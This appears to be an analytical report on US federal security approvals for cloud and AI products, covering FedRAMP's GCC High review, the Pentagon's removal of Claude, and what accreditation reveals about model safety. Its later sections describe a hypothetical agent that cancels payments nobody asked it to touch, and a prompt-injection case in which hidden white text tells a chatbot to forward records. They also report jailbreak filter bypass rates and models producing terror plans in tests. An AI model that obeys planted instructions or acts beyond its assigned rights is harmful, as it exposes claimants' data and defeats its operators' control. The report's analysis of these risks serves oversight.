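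Very little has changed at the High level for an AI company that wants its own approval. Every High entry in the table of dates belongs to Microsoft or Amazon, and Anthropic's High product runs under Palantir's approval. In 2025 FedRAMP planned to open a High pilot by September 2026, starting with the largest cloud providers, most of which already have High approval. The pilot has slipped to late 2026. In October FedRAMP published draft requirements for products hosted on a cloud, which may bring in other companies.

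FedRAMP expects to open Class D to everyone in early 2027 and will stop accepting new applications through the old route on 11 June. If Class D slips by another six months and that deadline stays, new vendors seeking High authorization will have no way to apply, and agencies that need AI for their most sensitive unclassified data will be limited to the hosts they have now.

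## Whether an early lead lasts: Microsoft's government cloud and Claude at the Pentagon

Agencies already use Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, a version of Office 365 email, file and meeting software for government offices and defence contractors, for their most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP approved it on 26 December 2024, more than four and a half years after the review began, although its own reviewers had just written that they lacked confidence in the product's security. By then, too many agencies depended on it for FedRAMP to reject it. Anthropic's Claude also had a long head start, on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the department got rid of it in a little over seven months.

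### What FedRAMP asked Microsoft for

ProPublica reconstructed the GCC High review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department reviewed GCC High first. Its rules let only US citizens work on its IT systems unless it grants a waiver, and its specialists believed GCC High could meet that standard. Microsoft hired a third-party assessor, and the department did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized the product and soon deployed it across the department.

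Her decision put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as a product under review, which amounted to free advertising. Other agencies could also deploy it during the review.

When the package reached FedRAMP in April 2020, the reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace how data moves between servers and mark where it is encrypted. An email from a prosecutor to a colleague, for example, may pass through one server that scans it for viruses and another that files a copy. The first server has to decrypt the message to scan it, so anyone who controls that server can read it. If the server doesn't encrypt the message again before sending it on, anyone who intercepts it on the way to the next server can read it too. A provider can write in its security plan that the service encrypts email without mentioning any of these gaps.

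GCC High bundles many services, and Microsoft told the reviewers that diagramming them all would be too difficult. The reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service, as a minimum test. Months later, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where data is encrypted and decrypted along its route. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the level of detail it wanted, but Microsoft's diagrams still fell short, and one former reviewer said the team never got past Exchange.

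John Bergin, a former Army official who became Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". He said something would always be missing because there was no standard for the drawings. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown.

Bergin has a point, since a vendor can't meet an unwritten standard, but FedRAMP had sent a template, and members of its team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Two people who worked on cloud services for federal customers had a simpler explanation, that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products. People familiar with the technology blamed the decades-old code beneath them. If they are right, the missing diagrams were themselves a security problem, because a company that can't trace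 the route of its customers' data can't be sure that encryption covers all of it. Microsoft accepts that its systems are unusually complex but says that they meet federal requirements and that it has made redesigning them a priority since 2023.

### The assessors Microsoft paid

A third-party assessor should catch problems like this before FedRAMP sees the package. But the vendor hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise a client in writing, so it encouraged them to tell its reviewers in confidence what they would not put in a report.

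According to a former reviewer, both of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies this, saying that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, that Microsoft submitted every diagram the rules required, and that its conversations with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire declined to answer questions, and Microsoft says it knows of no back channel.

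One former reviewer's account is not enough to establish who is right, but FedRAMP did have doubts about Kratos during the review. It thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end with a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos confirms this, though it disagreed with the decision, and says it gave some of its assessors extra training.

GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. It said an assessor who finds a problem should record it formally so the vendor can fix it. A formal record would be better than a private warning, because an agency that reads the package sees only the formal report. But an assessor who records a problem risks losing the client, and Microsoft had already changed assessment firms once during this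 review, for reasons neither company has explained.

### Why FedRAMP approved it anyway

In the summer of 2023, FedRAMP learned that Chinese state hackers had broken into GCC, the cheaper government version of the same software, which FedRAMP had already approved. The hackers stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. The White House's chief information security officer called Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's interim director, and Conrad came away believing he had support to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else.

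In October 2023 he told Microsoft that the review was over. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company, and they still couldn't tell whether it encrypted all its data. If Microsoft wanted approval, it would have to start again.

A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Bergin complained to the department, a Microsoft customer, about lost sales and pressed it to use its influence. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across the table from Conrad. Bergin argued that the assessor and the Justice Department had already reviewed GCC High and that FedRAMP should essentially accept their findings. Two people who attended said that Rogers agreed with him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says that her hiring was unrelated to the review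 and that she stands by her evaluation.

Rogers had her own reasons to want the product approved. If hackers got in without that approval, she would be the official who had accepted the risk. Her department thought the cloud was an improvement on its old data centres, and it couldn't easily stop using the product because removing widely deployed software is expensive and technically difficult. As the sponsoring agency, the Justice Department provided the first independent check on Microsoft, but by this stage it needed Microsoft to pass.

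Meanwhile, other agencies had taken the department's authorization as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. As the review stalled, some contractors worried that they were out of compliance and could lose their contracts. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about it.

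Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team put the argument over diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It got through only Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team's summary recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". When ProPublica read this to Bergin, he called it "pretty damning" and said he would expect such language in a rejection. Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

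The team approved the product because refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". It judged that conditional approval with continued oversight would be a "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, noted unknown risks and told agencies to review the package carefully.

There is a reasonable case for approving GCC High with conditions. Each agency authorizes its own use, so a refusal might have left GCC High running at the Justice Department and elsewhere, with no agreement about what Microsoft had to fix. Microsoft says it has met the conditions, but they are worth little unless someone checks them, and FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees, whose main job is to issue approvals quickly. Revoking the certification now would probably disrupt more customers than refusing it would have in 2024.

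GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It says FedRAMP has strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that its role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. That defence doesn't fit the GCC High approval, because the reviewers had complained that they lacked that information.

At least one of the unknown risks turned out to be real. In 2025 Justice Department officials discovered that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government systems, including GCC High, which the department had chosen partly to keep non-citizens away from its data. A department employee says officials learned of the engineers from ProPublica. Microsoft did not mention them in its written security plan, though it says it told department officials about them before 2020. It has stopped the practice.

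The case supports the claim that an early lead lasts, but heavy use came before approval, whereas the claim usually assumes the reverse. One department's signature let the product spread, and that spread led FedRAMP to approve it. The long review probably cost Microsoft some sales, but each new customer during those years made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse. Refusing would have been much easier in 2020, when the Justice Department had only just deployed the product.

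### How Claude reached the classified networks

Claude reached US defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024 through Palantir and Amazon, which already had approved systems for classified work. Anthropic also needed its own clearance. The Pentagon's security agency vetted it for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on partners' platforms. Staff used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

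Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model of its kind publicly known to be in use on classified networks, even though Microsoft had approval to run OpenAI's models there. Claude was already part of a system that analysts used, and approval alone was not enough for OpenAI's models to displace it.

### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Those limits were in place while the department vetted the company, cleared it and signed the $200 million agreement. The court found no sign that anyone in the department considered the limits a security risk at the time.

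In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new chatbot platform for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" language in every contract for buying AI.

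Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He argued that surveillance law predates AI and doesn't account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

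The department's argument was about who controls a military tool. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

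Michael's strongest argument is that no commander wants to phone a software company for permission during an attack. The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-operation is much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see the department's prompts and can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it. The limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and rested its argument on whether it could trust the company.

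On 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The department would have had little reason to threaten compulsion if it could easily have replaced Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

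### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that already relied on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the products. That period ended at the start of September.

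Removing Anthropic as a supplier took more than ending a contract, because much of the department's Claude use ran through other companies' software. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company objected to the use of a law meant to prevent sabotage and to the attempt to stop contractors from working with it too.

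Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and told him they were "very close".

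A designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges gave more weight to the military conflict then under way than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic's win in San Francisco therefore did not stop the removal, and Judge Lin's injunction had never required the department to use Claude.

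On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised the possibility that restricted models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who "manipulates" how a product works. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

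The majority also responded to Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter a deployed model. It said the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. This is a fair reply, but every developer shapes its models in training, including those that now supply the department. Cloud hosts and the department also test each new Claude model before they approve it for operations. The majority did not think less drastic steps would be enough, because examining every use of Claude by every large contractor would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

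Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive acts, and that it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Claude's security approvals, which the department had helped grant, did not prevent any of this. According to the two courts' accounts, neither Michael's memo nor the majority's reasoning depended on a failed security control.

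### Getting Claude out

The Pentagon's 1 May agreements with eight other companies did not immediately provide working replacements for Claude. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that use of Claude had ended.

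| Period in 2026 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 1 May | From the ban to the agreements with eight companies | 63 |
| 1 May to 8 June | Replacements still in testing at the end of the period | 38 |
| 8 June to 10 September | About 90 percent of classified work moved | 94 |
| 10 September to 5 October | The remainder moved | 25 |
| Total | | 220 |

Michael also said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described a slower removal. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of the BBC's story, the department had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into many systems, including Maven. The summary puts the delay at about two months, though its dates imply about five weeks.

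Both accounts could be true if Maven moved early and smaller systems moved late. If the department was still testing replacements on 8 June, and "months ago" in September means early July at the latest, Maven would have had to switch within about four weeks. That would be quick, but possible for a platform the department had prioritized. Michael was also waiting for the D.C. Circuit's ruling when he spoke, and a smooth migration made the ban look less disruptive. The BBC account is probably the better guide to the removal as a whole, because Michael said that a tenth of the work was left after the deadline.

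Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later supported the official version. He told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar would know about Maven, but his company depends on the department's business. It is also unclear whether his claim covers the whole department, since press reports in April said that the National Security Agency, which is part of it, was deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

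The testing reported in June shows that the first stretch of the 220 days lasted at most about 100 days, and some of that time was spent negotiating contracts rather than accrediting replacements. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its models were already approved for Secret data on Microsoft's cloud, so an office willing to move there could have begun rebuilding its work at once. An office that wanted to stay on Palantir's platform had to wait for a new model there to pass the tests.

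The remaining 119 days were probably spent mostly on rebuilding workflows. Systems switched over three months or more, with some still moving in the autumn. Most would have switched together soon after the tests ended if approval of the new models had been the only obstacle. Staff had to connect another model to each system, rewrite the instructions that had worked with Claude, and check that the answers were still good enough to rely on. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members faced similar work on the products they sell to the government.

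The two kinds of delay overlap, however. An official may have to approve a system again when its main component changes, so some of the later months could also have been spent on security paperwork. Separating the two would require the date each system's official accepted the new model and the date its users stopped using Claude, and the department has published neither.

Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi test site immediately, the government's personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Treasury removed the models from its systems within a week. Staff at these agencies mostly lost a chatbot, which is easy to switch off, though the agencies had not necessarily found a replacement. Judge Lin's injunction stopped the order a month later, and GSA has since extended its Claude deal for civilian agencies. Still, the contrast between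 a week and seven months suggests that removing a model is much harder when it is integrated with other systems.

### Why one stayed and the other went

Much of the difference comes from who had the authority to end a product's use. FedRAMP could withhold its own approval of GCC High, but it could not tell the Justice Department to stop using the product, and the department supported Microsoft. At the Pentagon, the customer wanted to stop using Claude, and the president had ordered its removal. Hegseth could also set contractors a deadline to remove it, and eight other companies were ready to supply their models.

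GCC High is also harder to replace than Claude was. It holds a department's email and files, so replacing it means moving all of them and retraining everyone. In Maven, Claude read text and returned text, and Palantir could replace it with another company's model. Palantir kept its position after the dispute, and soldiers now use OpenAI's and xAI's models through the same platform, even though xAI's Grok had posted antisemitic messages the year before. An early lead may therefore last much longer for a company that hosts the work than for one that supplies a model to the host.

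Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, this is some of the best evidence of lock-in, because users got the tools they preferred only after a political order forced the change. The normal process had not led the department to try those tools seriously, even though approved OpenAI models were available.

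The removal was a political act, so it is weak evidence of whether a better or safer model would have displaced Claude through ordinary competition. Security reviews didn't decide either outcome. FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' findings, and the Pentagon excluded Claude, which had passed its reviews, after Anthropic refused a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. A win for Anthropic would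 remove the label, but the department could still buy from someone else. Claude would then have to get into systems that staff had just rebuilt around its competitors.

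## Whether approval says anything about a model's safety

FedRAMP's reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High, much of it trying to learn where Microsoft encrypted its customers' data. They would ask a company selling a chatbot the same questions, and hardly any of the answers would show what the chatbot tells people. But some security controls limit the damage a badly behaved model can do, so how much an agency learns from an approval depends on which failure it is worried about.

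### What the assessor looks at

Take the benefits office's letter-drafting chatbot again. Five kinds of control cover most of what a reader would think of as its security.

| Area | What an assessor checks | Bearing on the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can log in, with what rights, and how they prove who they are | Indirect: limits what a misbehaving model can reach |
| Encryption | Whether stored data and network traffic are unreadable to outsiders | None |
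| Logging | Whether the service records events and whether anyone reviews the records | Indirect: may help staff find bad behaviour afterwards |
| Patching | Whether the vendor scans for known flaws and fixes them on time | Almost none for the model, a lot for the software around it |
| Incident response | Whether the vendor has a plan for breaches, tests it and reports them | Only if someone counts the behaviour as an incident |

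Access controls can limit the harm an AI system does even when the model misbehaves. If a chatbot can open only one claimant's file at a time and can't send email, an attacker can't trick it into emailing out the whole caseload, whatever the model writes. An assessor who checks those limits learns something useful about the system's safety without testing the model itself.

Encryption can't help in the same way, because the model has to read the decrypted letter to answer it. Logs help only if they contain the text of the conversations and someone who knows benefits law reads them. Alerts for failed logins won't show a security team that a polite, well-formatted letter misstates the right of appeal.

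Patching works on known flaws that have a fix. A scanner compares the installed software with a published list of weaknesses, and the vendor replaces whatever is out of date. These lists don't include the phrases that get a model to break its rules. To block one, the vendor has to retrain the model or add a filter, and a different phrase may still work. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, that supports constantly monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is an argument against relying on any one-time check of security or safety.

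Incident response depends on what counts as an incident. In October 2026 the government offered a definition for AI in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices written mainly for organizations that train or test powerful agents. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or editing files, as well as producing text.) A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. A chatbot that misinforms a claimant falls outside this definition because it has taken no such action. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions also falls outside it, because an adversary did instruct the agent, and the case would presumably count as an ordinary cyberattack.

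### Five failures at the benefits office

Suppose the office buys an approved service and five things go wrong.

1. Leaked data. Claimants' conversations turn up in a search engine. Assessors look for this, and the NIST catalogue has one control on publicly accessible content and another against data leaving the system. Something similar happened to Grok's users in 2025, when hundreds of thousands of supposedly private chats appeared in Google results, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A competent assessment would probably have caught that. It is less likely to catch a model that quotes one claimant's file in a letter to another, because the leak then travels inside an answer that the system delivers as designed.

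2. Stolen credentials. An attacker logs in as a caseworker. Approval covers this failure best. Assessors check for a second login factor, a limit on failed attempts and a record of who logged in from where, and all of these work as well for a chatbot as for payroll software.

3. Manipulation by hidden instructions. A letter contains white text on a white background that tells the chatbot to forward claimants' records. An assessor might check for this, but the standard controls fit it badly. Input validation was built for questions such as whether a date field contains a date, and a letter with an instruction in it is still a valid letter. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a proposed defence for government chatbots, explains that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and so can't reliably tell them apart. OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be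 fully solved for agents. Accepting input only from trusted sources would work, but a benefits office gets its letters from the public.

4. Confident false answers. The chatbot tells a claimant that she has no right of appeal. No control in the five areas above covers this. In security, "integrity" means that nobody has tampered with the information, and a wrong letter that arrives exactly as the model wrote it passes. New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break housing and employment law before the city shut it down, according to Patil. A British benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, put 22,066 questions that citizens might ask to 11 models. They tried to answer nearly all of them, and their mistakes included wrong advice on who qualifies for welfare.

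5. Unauthorized actions by an agent. The office lets the chatbot edit the payments database, and it cancels payments that nobody asked it to touch. An assessor should check whether the agent's account has more rights than its job requires and whether the logs would show what it did. The agent needs some rights to do the job at all, however, and the assessor doesn't test whether it uses those well.

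An approved service has therefore been properly checked for the first two failures. The check for hidden instructions and agents was partial and somewhat accidental, and there was none for false answers, which probably worry the office's lawyers most.

A few controls in the NIST catalogue come closer to addressing a model's behaviour. One requires a system to behave predictably when it receives invalid input, and another requires a filter on the system's output. Neither is in the standard Moderate set. NIST wrote both with conventional software in mind, where it is usually clear what counts as invalid input or unexpected output.

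A vendor that adopts such a filter may still gain little safety from it. Patil tested a layered set of filters in simulation. They caught 70 percent of the attacks Patil had written to stand in for JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, but only 47 percent of those in the real collection. An assessor who confirmed that the service had a filter and that it worked as the vendor documented would have recorded the same result at either rate.

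### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST has been trying to adapt the catalogue to AI since 2025 through control overlays, each a list of controls selected and adjusted for one kind of system. It plans overlays for chatbots and other generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and companies that develop AI.

It makes sense to start from the existing catalogue of controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on, and that many organizations already use these controls. An agency could apply them to a chatbot without creating a second bureaucracy.

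NIST has been slow to produce its overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a first draft overlay early in the budget year beginning that October. In January 2026 it published an outline instead and postponed the first drafts until April to June (NIST 2026). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper and the outline when NIST last updated it on 20 October. NIST announced a change of name that day, because an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

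The order of publication is odd too. NIST put predictive AI first, generative AI second, developers third and agents last, with the series due in 2027 if resources allow. An agency that already has a chatbot has no official list of controls for it, while the outline covers models that predict when a machine will need repair or which job applicants will do well.

In the applicant example, a model reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and screens out the rest, and the employer updates it after each round of hiring. To write an overlay, NIST matches each attack in its own catalogue of known attacks on AI to controls, sets aside the controls the organization should already have at Moderate, and adapts the others. The finished overlay would help against a candidate who plants hidden text in a résumé, or an intruder who corrupts the hiring records used to train the model. It would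 not address a model that ranks people badly with no attacker involved, because the overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

The January outline names 59 candidate controls and enhancements, and NIST calls the list incomplete. They range from least privilege and output filtering to automatic voltage controls for power equipment. Perhaps half a dozen have much to do with how a model behaves. NIST lets organizations choose how many of its suggestions to adopt, so even those will be optional unless FedRAMP or an agency requires them.

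The developers' overlay may turn out to be the most relevant to safety. NIST would like it to link the controls to draft guidance from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, but lists that mapping as "resources pending". NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST could hardly have finished the controls in the agent overlay before this catalogue, because the method begins with a list of attacks.

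### The warnings about Grok

Overlays and assessments matter less if officials set aside bad results. xAI's Grok is the best case for checking whether they do, because several parts of the government examined the model and objected to it before the Pentagon agreed to use it on classified systems.

In November 2024 the National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several large language models and concluded that Grok raised particular security concerns that others, including Claude, did not. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) attributes this to people familiar with the review, who also said that it deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok under President Biden, concerned that the sources of its training data were hard to trace, that its safety guardrails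 were weak, and that xAI had not tried hard enough to attack its own product and fix the flaws it found.

GSA reached two different conclusions about Grok's safety. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the agency's AI safety team and its data scientists tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the problem. In September 2025, a few weeks after the White House had told GSA to put Grok back on the schedule, an official told FedScoop that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). By February 2026, a GSA team that studies AI had circulated a report on Grok's safety problems to the agency's top officials. According to The Wall Street Journal, the report found that the failures went beyond unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

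Much of the difference may come from testing "unguarded configurations." An AI company usually adds instructions and filters to its model, and a model that is acceptable with them can be dangerous without them. An agency that connects its own software directly to the model may get less of that protection. Each finding could therefore be correct for the setup that team tested. The first team may also have been under pressure to pass Grok, but there is no direct evidence of that.

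Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants Grok out of the government, says in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that the GSA warnings described the model as overly compliant and open to manipulation. Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed* that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA. GSA kept Grok off USAi, its site for trying out models, largely for safety reasons, even as officials there were told to display xAI's logo.

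The Pentagon's responsible-AI team, led by Matthew Johnson, sent memos up the chain of command describing Grok's safety issues and questioning whether it met government ethics standards. Johnson stepped down in mid-February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Asked for comment, he pointed to a post praising his team and describing the "impossible situations" it had faced.

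Officials did not address the findings in detail. Josh Gruenbaum of GSA said the agency rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures in keeping Grok on the schedule. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper. In January, Musk had limited Grok's image tools to paying customers after an outcry over sexual images of children.

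Most of this comes from unnamed people, and the NSA's review remains classified, so outsiders can't judge how serious the agency's concerns were. Some officials also found Grok useful because it was good at imitating an adversary in war games. That ability may come from the same trait that worried GSA, since a model that goes along with almost anything can play an enemy convincingly.

In November 2026, government auditors at GAO found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had security approval by then, so approval did not guarantee a good result on that test.

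Some offices avoided Grok because of what the NSA review found, which counts against one claim about the power of accreditation, that differences in safety never change what agencies use. But Grok lacked the approvals its rivals had, so these offices were not choosing between equally available models. Their decisions show only that some officials act on a bad result when they can see it. Civilian use is consistent with that. Reuters found Grok in only three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025, as The American Bazaar reported. A late start, the lack of FedRAMP approval and a weaker product could each also explain the low number.

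### The classified agreement was not an accreditation

On 23 February 2026 Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that xAI had signed an agreement to let the military use Grok on classified systems. A defence official confirmed it. xAI had accepted a term allowing all lawful uses, which Anthropic was refusing. Eight days later Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The department thus turned from Anthropic's model to xAI's, which its own intelligence agency had flagged in a review that was more favourable to Anthropic's.

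Critics and supporters tended to treat this as approval. Public Citizen wrote that the administration had pushed Grok into classified systems. But xAI had signed a contract about terms, and someone still had to accept the security risk of each system that would run the model. xAI's own description of its government work was mostly about the future. The company wrote that it would make a family of models available for classified work, and described what its platform could do "when made generally available at IL5", the level for sensitive unclassified data.

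In April xAI was still pursuing a FedRAMP High authorization for civilian agencies, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor, according to FedScoop's *xAI is working to get Grok approved for wider government use*. Classified systems don't go through FedRAMP, so a company can hold a deal for the government's most sensitive systems before it is authorized for ordinary ones.

Parnell said in February that deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot portal, would happen "in the very near future", but the Department of War did not launch Grok there until 31 August. ChatGPT was added at the same time (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both are cleared for sensitive unclassified work, according to Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil*.

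The strongest evidence of earlier classified use comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), an article in The Hill, reports that Cameron Stanley, who holds that post, swore in June that a government version of Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. The Justice Department was using his statement to defend an xAI data centre near Memphis, so Stanley had a strong reason to stress how much the military needed it. A week earlier, Tech Times had reported that the department was still testing xAI's models for its classified systems. The two accounts could both be true if one targeting system already ran Grok while officials tested it for others. In that case some official accepted the risk of using it to choose targets, and neither the February agreement nor Stanley's account shows what evidence that official had.

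Warren's March letter requested a copy of the agreement, the department's response to the GSA and NSA concerns, and a description of any testing and evaluation of Grok, which she called typical for defence purchases. She also asked what would stop Grok from contributing to a mistaken choice of target. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, goes further and argues that the government's own AI guidance requires it to suspend Grok until it has completed a full safety review. A system could have an ATO without anyone having answered these questions about how the model behaves.

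### New models under an old approval

Grok at least drew attention because it was a new product from a new supplier. A supplier can also add a new model to a product that agencies already use, without any new approval decision.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise got them a day later. The Department of Health and Human Services gave all its staff access to several of them from late July. These models were covered by the Moderate approval that FedRAMP had granted in April, when OpenAI named GPT-5.5 as one of its most powerful models in the service.

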